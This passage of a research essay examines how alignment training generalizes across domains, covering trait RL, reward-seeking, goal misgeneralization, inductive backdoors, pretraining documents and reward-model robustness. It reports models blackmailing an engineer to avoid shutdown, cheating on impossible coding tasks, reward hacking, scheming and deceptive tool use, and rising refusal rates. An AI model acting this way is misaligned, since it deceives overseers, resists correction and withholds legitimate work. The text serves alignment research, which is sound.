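| All except health and science | health evaluations | "similar gains" | not stated | not stated |

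Under the persona account, a model with a firmer good character should also be harder to shift from it with instructions. The team prefaced health questions with instructions to act as a bad medical adviser. The baseline's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trained model's from 0.455 to about 0.336. Instructions to act as a careful adviser helped both models by about the same amount, so the training hadn't simply made the model ignore role instructions. The trained model also held up better under later fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, though there it was compared with a model that had not been through RL.

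In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the core experiment with open models. They used their own synthetic data because OpenAI had not released its training data. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, the training improved the traits in held-out domains and results on alignment benchmarks, and made the model more resistant to harmful personas. The effects were much weaker on two other models. The researchers suspect that their data wasn't good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models had less room to improve. Alternatively, the base model may matter more than the trait view implies.

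### What else could explain the gains

Training and test prompts can still have much in common after a topic is removed from training. Conversations about health and engineering can share a format, a type of dilemma and a grader who prefers careful answers. Askin and colleagues' results make this a serious concern, since a model that has learned to give good medical advice may give better advice on other subjects without becoming fundamentally more honest. The coding result is the best answer to this concern, because cheating on a test differs from medical advice in both topic and task. The outside evaluations also vary in format and grading, and physicians wrote the rubrics for some of the health evaluations.

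Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use data from real users or production traffic. The trained model did better on 14 of these, which counts against the idea that it had only learned to behave well on artificial tests. However, the average gain on the 16 was only 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 across all 53, which implies an average of about 11.5 on the other 37. The benefit looks real but considerably smaller on the prompts that most resemble deployment.

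The baseline was not trained on the new conversations, so their content, rather than the reward, might have produced the gains. To check this, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for good traits improved significantly on seven. This is strong evidence that the reward produced the gains. The team did not report a matching control for the health-only run.

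Refusals are a bigger problem than the headline numbers suggest. Across the alignment evaluations, the trained model refused 23.9% of the time, against 13.2% for the baseline, and in everyday chats 2.7% against 1.5%. To see what remained, the researchers compared only the cases where neither model refused. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of those 20 measure the very traits it trained on. The average gain on the other thirteen is about 0.061, and it is very uneven:

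| Evaluation | Baseline, neither refused | Trained model, neither refused | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.145 | 0.364 | +0.218 |
| Medical questions | 0.338 | 0.417 | +0.078 |
| Deceptive tool use | 0.050 | 0.122 | +0.072 |
| Scheming | 0.549 | 0.551 | +0.002 |
| Deception in written reasoning | 0.613 | 0.610 | −0.003 |

The trained model scored better on scheming and deceptive reasoning mostly because it declined more often. Declining can be the right thing to do when the alternative is to deceive someone. But a general increase in caution would also make a model decline more often, and a developer who wants honest reports about code would not get them from a model that declines to report. More frequent refusals can't explain the coding gain, because refusals fell on those tasks. However, the coding gain depends on the test. In a separate set of runs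 on impossible coding tasks, meant to check how easily a monitor could catch misbehaviour, the two models misbehaved about equally often (49.7% for the baseline and 47.3% for the trained model).

Better capability might account for some of the improvement too. The trained model scored 0.305 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering, while the baseline scored 0.234. It isn't obvious why training in fairness and truthfulness would raise that score. The traits about usefulness and careful planning may improve work of all kinds, or the two runs may have differed by luck, as separate RL runs can. The error bars cover variation between test samples, so they are little help in estimating how much the scores would change if OpenAI repeated the training. Still, luck is a poor explanation for the whole pattern, because several runs gave results in the same direction and an outside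 group replicated the finding on one model.

### Is there one trait to change?

If a single trait governed alignment, a model that did well on one alignment test should tend to do well on the others. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this on 13 OpenAI models with 33 evaluations. For each pair of evaluations, they calculated how similarly the two ranked the models, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average correlation was 0.107, which is higher than chance would produce (shuffled scores gave averages between −0.019 and 0.029) but still weak.

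They also computed the first principal component, the combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. It accounted for 28.2%. With so few models, some combination will always look important, and in shuffled scores the component accounted for between 15.3% and 20.8%. When they left out one evaluation at a time and predicted it using the component from the rest, the average correlation was 0.288, which fell to 0.165 after they adjusted for general capability. Even two benchmarks for reward hacking did not correlate strongly with each other.

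OpenAI's score for the beneficial traits correlated at 0.85 with a factuality evaluation and at 0.84 with one for deception, but at only 0.25 with the average alignment evaluation. These correlations are hard to reconcile with a single quantity called alignment and fit better with a handful of partly connected dispositions.

A defender of the trait view can reply that released models differ in size, age and training data all at once, and that noisy tests hide real connections. The training experiment changes much less at a time, so it is better evidence about what a single change can affect, and I would also give it more weight.

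Training moved many scores in the right direction, but because the correlations are weak, this could still reflect changes in several connected traits as easily as a change in one.

### Honesty, or giving the grader what it wants

Even if the training changed a general trait, that trait might not be honesty. It could be a tendency to infer what a grader will reward and produce that. A model with this tendency would also do well in health, law and engineering, and on most evaluations, because those have graders too.

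*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives this worry a formal basis. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

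An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a habit that suits one kind of task gains 0.02 in log-odds for every training step on that task. The strategy of working out what the grader wants gains only 0.015 per step, but it gains this on every task. It also starts out 10,000 times rarer than each habit, which puts it 9.2 behind in log-odds.

- With 1,000 steps on a single task, the habit gains 20 and the grader strategy 15. The strategy ends 14.2 behind.
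- With the same 1,000 steps spread over ten tasks, each habit gains only 2, because it gets only 100 steps. The grader strategy still gains 15 and ends 3.8 ahead, which makes it about 45 times as common as the habit on every task.

*Physics of RL*, an essay built around a toy model, similarly concludes that reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the training is diverse enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more diverse the training has to be.

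The example overstates how fast rare strategies grow, because it lets them grow as fast as common ones. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the reinforcement a behaviour gets from each batch depends on how well the behaviour scores and how many of the sampled responses show it, so a strategy that almost never appears gets almost no reinforcement. Training can also spread a trait that the reward does not target, because the responses that show it happen to score well. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to such traits.

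Varied training data favours both honesty and reward-seeking, because both work in every domain. If graders always recognise and reward honest answers, the two strategies receive the same reward. Wherever a grader prefers a confident falsehood, reward-seeking receives more, and training will favour it.

OpenAI's experiment offers some evidence against the worry. The health-only data were far less varied than the twelve-domain data, yet their effects also spread widely. If varied prompts were enough to teach a model to please any grader, the run that rewarded generic helpfulness on the same prompts should also have improved. This evidence is inconclusive because standard RL data made up 95% of every run and could already have taught the model to attend to its graders.

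A more direct test requires a conflict between the grader's preferences and someone else's. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in an RL run without safety training. They used synthetic documents to teach each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, then observed whose wishes it followed. Later versions followed the grader's wishes more. In a further test, with a copy of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to reward-hack, Apollo Research reports an average shift of 86% towards the grader's preference, compared with 33% for the unmodified model.

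In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after its RL on checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. So RL does not always make a model give more weight to its grader, and nobody has yet identified which difference between the runs explains the different results.

Højmark and colleagues' method would work well on the beneficial-trait models. A researcher could teach the health-only model that graders of code reports like to hear that everything works, while users want to know which tests failed. If the model then reports the failures, medical training has given it something close to honesty. If it claims that everything works, the training has taught it to give graders what they like, and its good results on the other evaluations would depend on the graders being right.

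## The view that the pretrained model decides what is learned

If the grader rewards honesty in every training example, being honest and pleasing the grader produce the same answers, so the training data can't teach a model the difference. According to the third view, which of the two the model learns depends mainly on the associations it formed during pretraining.

### The argument

The argument has three steps.

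1. Many different policies behave alike on the training prompts. Suppose the medical model will later face ten other kinds of prompt, such as code reviews and tax questions, and is either honest or dishonest on each kind. That makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, policies that all answer the medical prompts honestly.
2. The training data can't distinguish between these policies. A prompt outside the training set drops out of the RL objective, so all 1,024 policies earn the same reward.
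3. What the model does with code and tax questions therefore depends on which of these policies was most likely before the training began.

The formula from the persona account implies that if two hypotheses about how the assistant behaves predict the training data equally well, training doesn't change the odds between them, even with ten thousand more medical examples.

This view is weakest in assuming that if something other than the data influences what is learned, it must be the pretrained model. The starting odds cover everything besides the data that influences training, including the network's architecture, the training algorithm and the random order of the examples. To show that pretraining matters, a researcher has to change it while keeping the later training fixed.

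### An agent that ran past the coin

The argument predates today's assistants. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, and the agent had learned to go right. The researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

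One of their maze experiments better isolates the choice between colour and shape. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then tested it in mazes that contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. Nothing in training favoured colour over shape, yet the agent went for the gem 89% of the time.

These agents were trained from scratch, so their preference for colour can't have come from pretraining. Langosco and colleagues attribute such outcomes to inductive biases, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to find some solutions more easily than others. They expect agents to learn substitutes that are simpler than the intended goal or that bring reward more often. In a language model, pretraining adds to these biases and probably outweighs them, but experiments on game-playing agents can't test this.

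The games show that a small amount of data can be enough to separate two explanations. Goal generalization improved greatly when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that repeated the CoinRun experiment, found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere. In the dispatcher experiment by Baines and colleagues, a 2% share of conflicting demonstrations likewise overrode the motive learned from the documents. So the second step of the argument fails once the training set includes a few cases where the candidate explanations predict different behavior. But someone has to think of both explanations first, which is easy with a coin and a wall and much harder with the 1,024 policies.

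### Old bird names and the Terminator

A language model has learned far more before fine-tuning than a game agent has before its training. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asked for a bird species and the assistant gave a name used in the 19th century but not today. The model then answered questions on other subjects as if it were the 19th century. It said that the United States had 38 states and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

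An ordinary modern assistant would hardly ever give only archaic names, so the examples make it an unlikely explanation. But they fit equally well with a 19th-century assistant and with a modern one that uses old names only for birds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 19th-century assistant starts out 10,000 times less likely than the ordinary one, that the birds-only assistant starts out 1,000 times less likely than the 19th-century one, and that both are 50 times likelier than the ordinary assistant to produce each old name. After three examples, the 19th-century assistant is 12.5 times as likely as the ordinary one. After all 208, the ordinary assistant has a negligible probability, but the 19th-century assistant is still exactly 1,000 times as likely as the birds-only one.

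This view depends entirely on the starting odds, so they need an explanation. Betley and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1's pretraining data included many texts by 19th-century people and none by people who write like Victorians only when asked about birds. They also cite an earlier finding on harmful medical advice, that learning the narrow misbehaviour took a larger change to the model's weights than learning the broad one, for the same fit to the data. This supplies a missing part of the persona account, which needed the character who is malicious throughout to start with higher odds than the one who only sabotages code.

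In the Terminator experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the later films, who protects people. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it sometimes adopted the goals of the killer the same actor plays in that film. The training data contained only benevolent goals and never used 1984 as a trigger. If fine-tuning only made the trained answers and close paraphrases more likely, the model should have favoured "defend" over "terminate".

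One reader objected that the goals were specific enough for anyone who knew the films to recognise the character. The researchers agreed, but replied that the films also support the opposite answer. In *Terminator Genisys*, whose version of the character appears in the training data, he has been protecting Sarah since 1973 and still is in 1984. So even a developer who knows that a model will draw on its background knowledge can't tell which part it will use.

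Betley and colleagues admit that they are explaining their results after the fact. One of their experiments is also evidence against the view that the pretrained model alone decides what is learned. They trained GPT-4.1 to act as a particular US president when a string of digits contained that president's number, and left some presidents out of the training data. The model learned to identify the missing presidents perfectly with some random seeds but stayed at chance with others, even though every run used the same base model and progress on the training data looked similar in both groups.

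### Love, freedom and reward models

A more direct test is to change the base model and keep the training data the same. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did this with reward models, which usually start out as language models. They asked a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, which finds the best and worst one-token answers without sampling.

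One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom". To see how general this was, Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing ever. They used word lists that psychologists had sorted into agency (pursuing one's own goals, as in "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, as in "love" and "friends"). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did, except on questions about the worst thing ever, where the pattern reversed.

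This is a difference of degree. The ten top-scoring tokens of the Llama-based models still included more communion words (3.67 on average) than agency words (2.33). The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and zero agency words.

The researchers found the same pattern in the language models underneath, including the pretrained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, which had never been through assistant training. They also compared the instruction-tuned versions by turning the mathematics of RL around. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy for a reward $r$ is proportional to the starting model times $e^{r/\beta}$. So for any two models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, one can work out the reward that would turn the first into the second:

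$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. The raw ratio is extreme for junk tokens that neither model would write, so the team gave more weight to tokens that at least one of them might. The reward that would turn Gemma into Llama had "Freedom" at the top and "Love" near the bottom. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of models from the two families.

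To find out how long the difference lasts, the team trained its own reward models from instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset suggest that overcoming most of the difference takes roughly 100,000 pairs.

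Two results suggest that even this may not be enough. Reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both of the others after training on 100,000 pairs. Two published reward models, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, though their developers had used a method designed to preserve more of the original language model.

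This is good evidence that the base model affects what a reward model scores highly, since nothing else differed in the controlled runs. The effect on conduct is less clear, because a higher score for the word "freedom" doesn't necessarily change how a reward model scores a false report about software tests. Training on preference data shrank the gap even though few labellers are likely to have compared love with freedom, so training on other prompts had some effect on this one.

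### Changing the starting point with documents

If the pretrained model matters this much, a developer could try to change it before alignment training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained the same taste in cheese, either by a liking for affordable things or by a liking for American ones. They then trained both copies on the same chats, in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

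When Baines and colleagues repeated this on six open models, the results were mixed. Documents about American values might make a model pro-American even without the cheese chats, so the team measured how much larger the documents' effect was when the chats followed. This extra effect was clearly positive in six of twelve cases, marginal in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five. The model with the strongest extra effect for affordability showed none for America, and vice versa. Each case had only one training run, so some of this may be noise.

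In the largest test of documents about AI, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only what the text said about AI. They then asked the models 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. They had generated thousands of documents about an AI in a similar situation for each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, podcasts and other writing about AI safety. The remaining questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any assistant training.

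| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added: AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added: AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. With instructions in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the good documents made misaligned choices 9% of the time on the matched questions, compared with 34% for the model trained with ordinary text. Adding the good documents only in the last 1% of base training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout (15.2% misaligned choices after SFT and DPO, compared with 13.2%).

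A commenter on the LessWrong post about *Alignment Pretraining* suspected that much of the effect came from the documents' similarity to the test questions. The fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions is reasonable evidence against this, although those questions have the same format and cover similar risks.

Two other results fit the theory badly. After SFT and DPO, the model trained on the bad documents behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. And training on the good documents did not protect against emergent misalignment, although under the theory a model that starts out associating AI with good conduct should be harder to misalign.

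### Anthropic's constitution and stories

Anthropic came to the same idea after finding that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered whether some part of training had encouraged this, but concluded that it happened mainly because the safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat. In its account, a model placed in a scenario with tools fell back on its pretraining, treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continuing the way AIs in such stories behave. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

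The team then trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should think and behave) and on stories about AIs that live up to it. The stories did not target blackmail or the other test scenarios, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. With a large, well-made set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Adding more documents kept helping up to about 350 million tokens.

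To test whether the gain would last through RL, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only generic SFT. The other three trained on the constitution documents first, followed by generic SFT, SFT on harmlessness, or SFT on questions about the model's values. The researchers then trained all four with RL on prompts about harmlessness. The gain from the documents persisted, and they report that the documents and the RL reinforced each other.

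The documents did not fully change the character the model plays. The trained models answered questions about values differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

### Why the results disagree

OpenAI's experiment, described earlier, used documents from the set that Tice and colleagues had published. It found an effect on questions close to the documents. Whether the documents were good or bad made little difference in chat and none when the model acted as an agent.

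| | Tice and colleagues | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch | Claude models | similar to o4-mini |
| Documents | AIs facing choices like those in the test, 5.5 billion tokens | constitution and stories, up to about 350 million tokens | 230,000 from Tice and colleagues, about 340 million tokens |
| Later training | SFT and DPO, with some safety data | SFT, then RL for harmlessness | SFT and RL on maths, coding and reasoning, no safety data |
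| Main tests | two-choice questions | blackmail and other honeypots | two-choice questions, chat, agentic tasks |

The type of document might explain why Anthropic and OpenAI got different results. Anthropic's documents laid out principles and portrayed a character, while OpenAI's mostly showed an AI making one choice in one situation. Quantity can't explain the difference, because their largest document sets were about the same size. But document type doesn't explain why OpenAI found a smaller effect than Tice and colleagues did with documents from the same set.

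Later training is a more plausible explanation. Tice and colleagues used no RL. Anthropic's RL rewarded harmlessness, which pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. Only OpenAI tested whether the effect survives a long stretch of unrelated RL.

The dispatcher experiments suggest that what a model learned before alignment training affects what it learns from that training. In one set of runs by Baines and colleagues, training on documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34 points when SFT on ambiguous examples came next. When the researchers instead used RL without written reasoning, the documents raised it by only 8 points, and the models mostly chose profit.

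OpenAI's pipeline also had no demonstrations of good conduct for the documents to explain. Li and colleagues found that training one Qwen model on documents and then on demonstrations cut its misconduct from 68% to 5% on tests where it acted as a company's email agent. Neither alone brought the rate close to 5%.

Training on documents that describe a behavior seems to have a weak effect when the training data doesn't also demonstrate that behavior. Baines and colleagues described seven rules in documents and demonstrated five of them. Compliance with the other two rose from 19% to 53% in their largest model, but only from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) credit chat fine-tuning with making positive traits robust on unfamiliar prompts in Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

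The tests differed too. All three of OpenAI's models did much better on the two-choice questions than the models of Tice and colleagues, which left less room for documents to help. The one scenario that both companies used in some form is blackmail, and there they partly agree. OpenAI counts it among the chat tests, and it was one of two on which the "good" and "bad" copies clearly differed. The copy trained on good documents behaved better than the one trained on bad documents. (On the other test, which covers difficult trade-offs in twelve domains, the "bad" copy did better.)

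OpenAI's finding of no effect on agents comes from tests of covert rule-breaking and of cheating on impossible coding tasks. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that documents would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that encourages it. The two companies' results therefore conflict less than they first appear to. Differences in later training and in the tests probably explain most of the remaining disagreement. Using Anthropic's documents in OpenAI's training pipeline would show how much the type of document adds.

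### Differences that appear only later

Two models can also behave alike after SFT and still respond differently to the next stage because of the text they were last trained on in pretraining. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of an early version of a small OLMo 2 model. They trained each copy on 500 million more tokens of one kind of text, such as web pages, mathematics or safety text, and then applied identical SFT to all six. The copies scored within about one point of each other on refusals, instruction-following and capability.

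The researchers then applied the same DPO training, which as a side effect made the models refuse fewer harmful requests. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points for the web-text copy and by 24.0 points for the safety-text copy, whose training text consisted of harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. A copy trained on discussions of values and on rules for models gained little or no protection, which suggests that documents about good conduct are not all equally effective.

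Safety text helped only when it came last. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents about compassion, also suggests that text seen late in training may be more salient to a model. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, the effect nearly vanished when the final text was a tiny fraction of the pretraining before it, so 500 million tokens might do little for a model trained on trillions.

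*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) provides evidence against a large role for the base model. It reports on five models fine-tuned to show an unsafe or a sycophantic persona. The researchers compared how often the persona appeared in the training domain and in other domains. After they rescaled the rates with a probit transformation, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, the models followed roughly the same line. A line fitted to all but one of the models explained a median of 94% of the variation in the remaining model for sycophancy and 67% for the unsafe persona.

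If each base model generalized in its own way, these predictions should have been much worse. However, the training data in that experiment made clear which persona to learn. The base model may therefore matter most when the data are ambiguous about what to learn, and much less for how far a learned trait spreads. Models may also share a line because they learned from similar web text.

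## Whether reward models judge correctly on prompts they were not trained on

Adding coding prompts to RL doesn't help if the reward model misjudges the answers, so the reward model's judgment also has to carry over to new prompts. For example, a reward model trained on comparisons of medical answers might score "all tests pass" above "two tests fail" even when two tests failed. The policy would then learn to lie about code from prompts the developer added to make it honest.

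Most experiments on this question measure accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the one that people (or a strong language model) preferred. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

### Translating the prompt, the response or both

Unfamiliar prompts usually come with unfamiliar responses, so it is hard to tell which caused a reward model's error. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) used translation to separate the two in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They took an open reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, and a dataset of English texts with pairs of summaries that people had compared. They machine-translated the texts (the prompts), the summaries (the responses), or both into French, Spanish and German.

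| Text (prompt) | Summaries (responses) | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Accuracy fell by 2.0 points with new prompts, 6.6 with new responses, and 7.9 with both. The last column shows the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is 80% confident should be right 80% of the time. Translated prompts did not widen this gap, but translated summaries clearly did. Poor translation may explain part of the loss on translated summaries, because it can erase the difference that people saw between two summaries.

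The researchers also inserted, deleted and replaced increasing numbers of random words in the responses. As the responses got stranger, the reward model's accuracy fell sooner than its confidence did, so it was most overconfident about responses only somewhat unlike its training data. A policy partway through RL probably writes responses about this different from the training data. On very strange responses, the reward model's confidence fell too, and its calibration became excellent.

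LeVine and colleagues tried to turn the scores into a warning signal for unfamiliar input:

$$S = -\log\left(e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}\right),$$

which is high when both responses score low. It separated translated responses from English ones moderately well (73% on a measure where chance is 50%) and translated prompts poorly (63%). Some of this weakness may be built in, because pairwise training fixes only the gaps between scores. Adding $c$ to both scores lowers $S$ by $c$ and leaves the training loss unchanged.

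### A robust judge, or one that ignores the prompt

Even when LeVine and colleagues made the prompts completely random, the reward model's accuracy fell less than they expected. This is odd, because judging which of two summaries is more faithful to a text requires seeing the text. When accuracy changes little with the prompt, the reward model may be handling unfamiliar prompts well, or its scores may depend little on the prompt.

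To see the difference, split the score into three parts:

$$r(x,y) = a(x) + b(y) + m(x,y).$$

Here $a$ depends only on the prompt, $b$ only on the response, and $m$ on how well the two fit together. When the model compares two responses to one prompt, $a$ cancels:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \big[b(y_1) - b(y_2)\big] + \big[m(x,y_1) - m(x,y_2)\big].$$

If $m$ is always zero, the reward model's judgments don't depend on the prompt. It would pass any test of robustness to new prompts, and it could still be fairly accurate, because a clear summary tends to be better than a garbled one whatever the text was about.

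One way to measure $m$ is to score a response under the wrong prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) did this with current reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, scoring each response under its own prompt and four random others. In the five models with detailed results, a response scored highest under its own prompt 88% to 99% of the time, where chance is 20%. The wrong prompts lowered the score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations. The drop was smaller in four of the five models when the wrong prompt came from a related task.

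Some prompts might attract higher scores whatever the response, which would be $a$ and not $m$. To check, the researchers replaced every response with the same polite sentence, and the original prompt then scored highest only 19% to 21% of the time. When they had a language model reword the prompts, the rewording accounted for at most about 5% of the variation in scores. A reward model that uses the prompt's meaning should react strongly to a wrong prompt and hardly at all to a paraphrase, as these did. So the pessimistic reading doesn't fit current reward models, although it may have fitted the small one from 2023.

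*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) tests whether a reward model still marks down an off-topic response when that response is longer or better polished than the on-topic one. This is harder than noticing that an answer belongs to another question. The paper reports that reward models trained with an extra penalty on irrelevant features such as length and polish were more sensitive to topic and less influenced by length, which suggests that ordinary training does not fully solve this problem.

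The term $a(x)$, which depends only on the prompt, cancels in pairwise tests, but it matters when a developer filters training data by keeping the highest-scoring responses across all prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed it by subtracting each prompt's average score on a separate set of responses. This didn't change how responses to the same prompt ranked, but the responses the filter kept were 0.07 to 0.33 points less helpful on a 0-to-4 scale. Among reward models they trained themselves, the version with the best pairwise accuracy (76.1%, against 75.3%) selected worse responses than a version that had also learned each prompt's average rating. High pairwise accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward model can compare responses to different prompts.

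### Sixty-nine shifts

A reward model most needs to match a response to its prompt when the prompt reverses which response is better. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, included many such cases among 69 distribution shifts. For each shift, they fine-tuned a reward model on one dataset and tested it on another. Their main model was LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta. Most of the shifts were meant only to be extreme, such as the one from Python programming to US history. The others were probes for particular wrong lessons the model might have learned.

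Reward models judged well even when the test prompts were extremely different from the training prompts. One fine-tuned only on Python problems picked the better answer to history questions 84% of the time, and one fine-tuned on easy pattern puzzles was right 75% of the time on much harder ones. The models seem to have learned in general what it means to follow an instruction.

The probes gave different results. In a simplified example from one probe, the prompt asks for an animal that barks and says not to answer in capitals, even though a capitalised answer would earn $100. After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, reward models often gave the higher score to the response that would earn the reward. They also favoured accurate answers when the instruction explicitly requested an inaccurate one, and favoured answers that repeated common misconceptions.

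Both results could arise if the fine-tuned reward model tends to favor responses to which the base model assigns higher probability. The reward model agreed with a rule that always picks the higher-probability response, without any fine-tuning, on 70% of test examples. It agreed with the correct label on only 66%. Across shifts, the reward model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.7 with the rule's accuracy.

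A history question has few correct answers and many wrong ones, so the right answer is usually the more predictable text. A reward model that favours predictable text will therefore do well on history without having learned anything relevant from Python. Clymer and colleagues report how much accuracy fine-tuning added to the rule of favouring predictable text, and how that rule compared with guessing, so we can work out where the accuracy came from. The figures below are in percentage points, scaled by the accuracy the model reached when trained on the test domain itself (close to 100% for most shifts).

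| Average accuracy relative to guessing | Picking the more probable response | Fine-tuned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme shifts | 24 above | 31 above |
| Probing shifts | 8 below | 1 above |

About three quarters of the apparent transfer on extreme shifts was available before fine-tuning. On the probes, where the rule does worse than chance, fine-tuning only brought the model back to about chance.

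It isn't obvious why a reward model would have this habit. Its final layer starts out random, so nothing in its design favours probable text, and training on flipped labels would give flipped results. The researchers considered three explanations:

- The rule might do well wherever the model is most capable. But the model was capable of nearly perfect accuracy on most of the test sets, and this capability hardly correlated with how well it generalized.
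- The model might have learned the rule from its training data, where the better response was usually more probable. In that case, training sets on which the rule works better should produce models that copy its mistakes more often, and this correlation was weak (0.2).
- Traits common in pretraining text, such as an agreeable tone, might simply be easier for fine-tuning to pick up. This is the view that the pretrained model decides what is learned, applied to reward models. Clymer and colleagues found only weak evidence for it.

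They also tried other ways of fine-tuning on the 15 hardest shifts. The best one looked for a single direction in the network's activations that separates good responses from bad. It beat standard fine-tuning, but on 6 of the 15 shifts it was still close to chance or worse. The benchmark's rules did not allow new kinds of training data, so the results don't show whether adding a few prompts containing bribes would have fixed the problem, as adding 2% conflicting levels did for the game-playing agents.

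### The reward hidden in a DPO model

A policy trained with DPO is also an implicit reward model. Its score for a response is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before DPO, so a response gets a high score if training made it more probable. Christian and colleagues used the same kind of log ratio to compare Gemma with Llama. An explicit reward model can start from the same language model and train on the same data with the same loss. The only difference is that an added layer, called the reward head, computes the score from the network's internal representation of the whole text.

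Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared implicit and explicit reward models in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both kinds on one of three preference datasets, using three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, and tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets. Neither kind had an advantage on the held-out pairs. On the other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in more than 90% of the comparisons, by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most. In one case, the implicit reward from a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model was more accurate than the explicit model on the held-out pairs (75.3% against 71.7%) but less accurate on the other datasets (66.3% against 68.3%).

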